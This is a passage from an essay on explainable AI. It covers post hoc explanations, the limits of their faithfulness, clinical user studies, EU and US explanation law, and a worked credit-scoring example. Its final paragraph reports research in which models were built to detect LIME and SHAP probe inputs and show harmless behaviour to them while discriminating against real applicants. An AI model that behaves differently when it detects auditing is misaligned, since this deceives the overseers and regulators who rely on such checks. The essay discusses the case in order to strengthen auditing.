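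The Dutch assumption differs because it changed the answer. Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's standard that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. One way to test an explanation is to remove every feature it treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. The slopes of the OR network at (1, 1) fail this test because they imply that both inputs are irrelevant, yet removing both changes the decision.

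Sullivan doubts that LIME and SHAP meet the standard either. In one comparison, the best explanation method matched the black box only about 85% of the time. But the standard applies to one decision at a time, so a method can meet it for one loan applicant and not for the next. A lender can check each case by running the model again, which the applicant usually can't do.

Scientists also know where the gas law stops working, and use a different equation at high pressure. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter argued in 2019 that people who receive a local approximation usually aren't told which cases it holds for, which is like giving the gas law to someone designing a high-pressure tank. This objection applies to most explanations in use, though developers could partly answer it by reporting how well the approximation fits and where.

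In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues called the apparent advantage of post hoc explanations in medicine "fool's gold", because a doctor who reads a plausible reason may feel that they understand the network when they don't. Rudin, who also criticizes these explanations, concludes that hospitals should use interpretable models. Babic and colleagues instead want regulators to focus on whether the black box is safe and effective, using clinical trials if necessary.

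Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's exact reasoning. It can improve a doctor's functional understanding, which is knowledge of what a system does rather than how it does it. They also argue that it can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI and help doctors justify their decisions. Trials can test the claim about accuracy.

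### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Researchers often train a network to predict something in nature and then explain the network, hoping to learn about nature. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this can fail even when the network is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

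If a lamp is wired to two switches so that either one turns it on, the OR network predicts perfectly whether the lamp is on. The network does this by counting the switches that are on and subtracting one if both are. That is a faithful explanation of the network, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the lamp, because nothing in the wiring counts or subtracts.

Real networks can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Oh and Jin discuss networks that earlier researchers trained to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. A swap test confirmed this, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from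 different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

Testing at new hospitals exposes such a shortcut only if it stops working there. Suppose sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can test. A network that detects the position will then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, so testing on ordinary patients can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to find or create an exception, such as a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do that, they need knowledge about the disease and about hospitals that they can't get from the network.

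A famous pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction matched the data, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is a faithful explanation of the model, but a doctor who concluded that asthma itself makes pneumonia less deadly and sent those patients home would put them in danger.

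Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses if scientists can test them or have some independent reason to take them seriously. Their argument doesn't apply to other uses of explanations. For example, a defendant who wants to know why a model rated them as high risk is asking about the model, and doesn't need an accurate theory of crime.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

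Human decision-makers are not very transparent either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that loan officers and judges rely heavily on intuition and first impressions, so a well-dressed applicant may get a loan that a scruffy one doesn't. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without noticing. Psychological experiments show that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

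Zerilli and colleagues think it is a double standard to require by law an account of a network's inner workings, because nobody gets such an account from a judge. Someone explaining why they stayed at home on Saturday might say that they are saving up for a house. That is a good explanation although it leaves out everything that happened in their brain. Officials explain their decisions in the same way, and a few sentences about the most important factors are normally enough. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think explanations of algorithms should have this same level of detail.

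Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is safer. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so others know roughly what to expect of them. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. A network may therefore discriminate in ways that no human official has, and a plausible explanation could help hide this.

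Models also differ from people in scale. One prejudiced loan officer affects the customers of one branch, while a faulty model can refuse people across a whole country. But a tester can give a model the same application a thousand times with only the address changed, which would be impractical with a loan officer. So it is reasonable to expect more of a model than of a person, but the extra scrutiny needn't mean a longer explanation for each applicant. The comparison with people also works less well after an accident. If an automated car crashes because of a technical fault, a sentence about its goals won't help engineers repair it.

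### Can a good track record replace an explanation?

Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on an explanation has also harmed patients. For decades surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

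The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that careful testing matters more than explanation when people know little about the underlying causes. If a black box detects more cancers than a readable model, choosing the readable one can lead to deaths, and he called a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice". Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a related view called computational reliabilism. A doctor can be justified in believing a system's results because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. The same reasoning seems right for AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has made predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and where data exist for comparison, a large share of the predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing its next prediction.

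But in *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge a common worry that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient. A doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis without being justified in acting on it, since the right treatment also depends on the patient's wishes. A reliability figure is an average over the cases tested, and the X-ray networks looked reliable until researchers tried them at other hospitals.

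A more accurate system may also do less good if doctors ignore it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have reason to take this preference into account. Suppose that doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, a black box 95% and an interpretable model 92%. If doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases, they will be right 87.5% of the time. If they follow the interpretable model in a random 90% of cases, they will be right 90.8% of the time. If they followed both equally often, the black box would give better results, so the argument depends on how doctors behave and needs evidence.

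### What explanations do to the people who read them

A good explanation should help people accept a model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study in *JAMA*, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the patients' X-rays.

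Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 |
| Sound predictions with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have exposed the biased models, since they highlighted things with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density for pneumonia. But showing them to participants recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the bias, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main problem here was that most participants didn't act on the useful warning in the maps, not that the maps were approximate.

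An explanation can also make people too willing to agree with an AI. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice about chest X-rays, explained either by marking the relevant part of the image or by showing typical images of the same condition. The marked image helped when the advice was right, with physicians answering correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the typical images. It gave almost no protection when the advice was wrong, with physicians answering correctly 23.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the typical images.

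Averages can hide large differences between users. Angus Nicolson and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound scans. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, a difference that could be due to chance, and some participants did worse with the explanations than without them.

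These results give limited support to the claim that explanations make doctors working with AI more accurate. The gains are small and come mostly from cases where the AI is right anyway. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi warned that advice that seems transparent can cause overconfidence, and recommended using explanations to audit models. Unlike a busy doctor who needs an answer, an auditor is looking for faults and has time to compare many cases.

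### What the law requires

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court ruled that this means an explanation the person can understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

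The Court therefore allows simplified explanations and even prefers them. But the requirement to describe the principles "actually applied" seems to exclude a surrogate model that correctly predicts a system's decisions from factors the system didn't use.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with serious effects that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that score people's credit. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give this right. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems.

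US law is more specific about credit. When a lender gives its principal reasons for refusing an applicant, it can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the rules, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

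The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The lender with a pass mark of 7 points gives 4 for a steady job, 3 for a home, 2 for a clean payment record and 1 for an old bank account, so an applicant with only the job and the old account scores 5. If half of those who just passed own a home and the other half have a clean record, their averages are 1.5 points for the home and 1 for the record, and the home is the applicant's biggest shortfall. If 40% of all applicants own a home and 70% have a clean record, the averages for all applicants are 1.2 and 1.4, and the record is the biggest shortfall. With only two missing items, both would appear on the notice. With twenty missing items, the lender's choice of comparison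 could determine which reasons the applicant sees.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told lenders that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from a statute and a binding regulation, not from guidance.

### One refused loan, four purposes

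Suppose the lender replaces its points system with a network that nobody can follow. In effect, the network still adds up the same points, but it also takes one point off anyone who lives in a certain district, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Nobody at the lender knows this. An applicant from the district has a steady job, a clean payment record and an old bank account. The applicant earns 7 points for these but loses 1 for the district, so the network refuses the loan.

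The lender explains its decisions with a surrogate, the old points system. The deduction changes the decision only for district residents with exactly 7 points, since those with 8 or more still pass. If a fifth of all applicants live there and 15% of them have exactly 7 points, the surrogate disagrees with the network in 3% of cases. Its fidelity is a high 97%, but in every case it gets wrong, the network refused someone because of where they live.

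**Contesting the refusal.** Leonelli calls a decision contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge it. The surrogate can't help this applicant, because it would have approved the loan. A method that explains single decisions might report that the applicant doesn't own a home. Owning one would have raised the score to 9, but the applicant can't dispute the report, because it is true. It también omits the deduction, which the applicant could dispute. For this purpose, an explanation can skip the network's arithmetic, but it has to include every factor that tipped this decision, however high its average fidelity.

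"You would be approved if you owned a home" may be good enough for an applicant who only wants a loan, even though it leaves out the deduction. It must still be right about what will happen next time. Sullivan points out that this depends on how things are connected in the world as well as in the model. If the applicant would have to give up their steady job to move to the only home they can afford, the network will refuse them again. The lender also has to keep using the same model, or at least honour the advice. Because useful advice can leave out the main reason for a decision, Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien have suggested presenting it as a recommendation instead of an explanation.

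**Finding a fault in the model.** A developer can tolerate much less accurate explanations, because they can look at many cases and check every lead. Suppose a method highlights the district in only 40% of the refusals that the district caused. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all 20 of 20 such refusals is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 27,000. False alarms only take time to rule out, since the developer can change the district in a file and run the network again. But looking at more cases doesn't help if the method misses the same thing every time. The surrogate doesn't have the district as an input, so it would miss the fault however many cases the developer checked.

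**Proving discrimination.** A single explanation is poor evidence of discrimination, even if it is accurate. A better test is to take the files of everyone in the district, change only the district, and run the network again. In this example, 15% of them would go from refusal to approval, which proves that the network uses the district. Finding out whether it disadvantages the minority requires a separate comparison of approval rates between ethnic groups. Those rates could differ even without the deduction, for instance if fewer members of the minority own homes. Whether such a difference is unlawful by itself depends on the law.

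An explanation from the lender is even weaker evidence, because a dishonest lender can manipulate it. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that recognised the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP use and gave harmless answers to those inputs, but discriminated against real people. The explanations hid the feature that mattered most. Sullivan notes that attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, so using several methods offers some protection. But a regulator who can run the network on real files, or see its decisions about thousands of people, doesn't have to rely on the lender's explanation.
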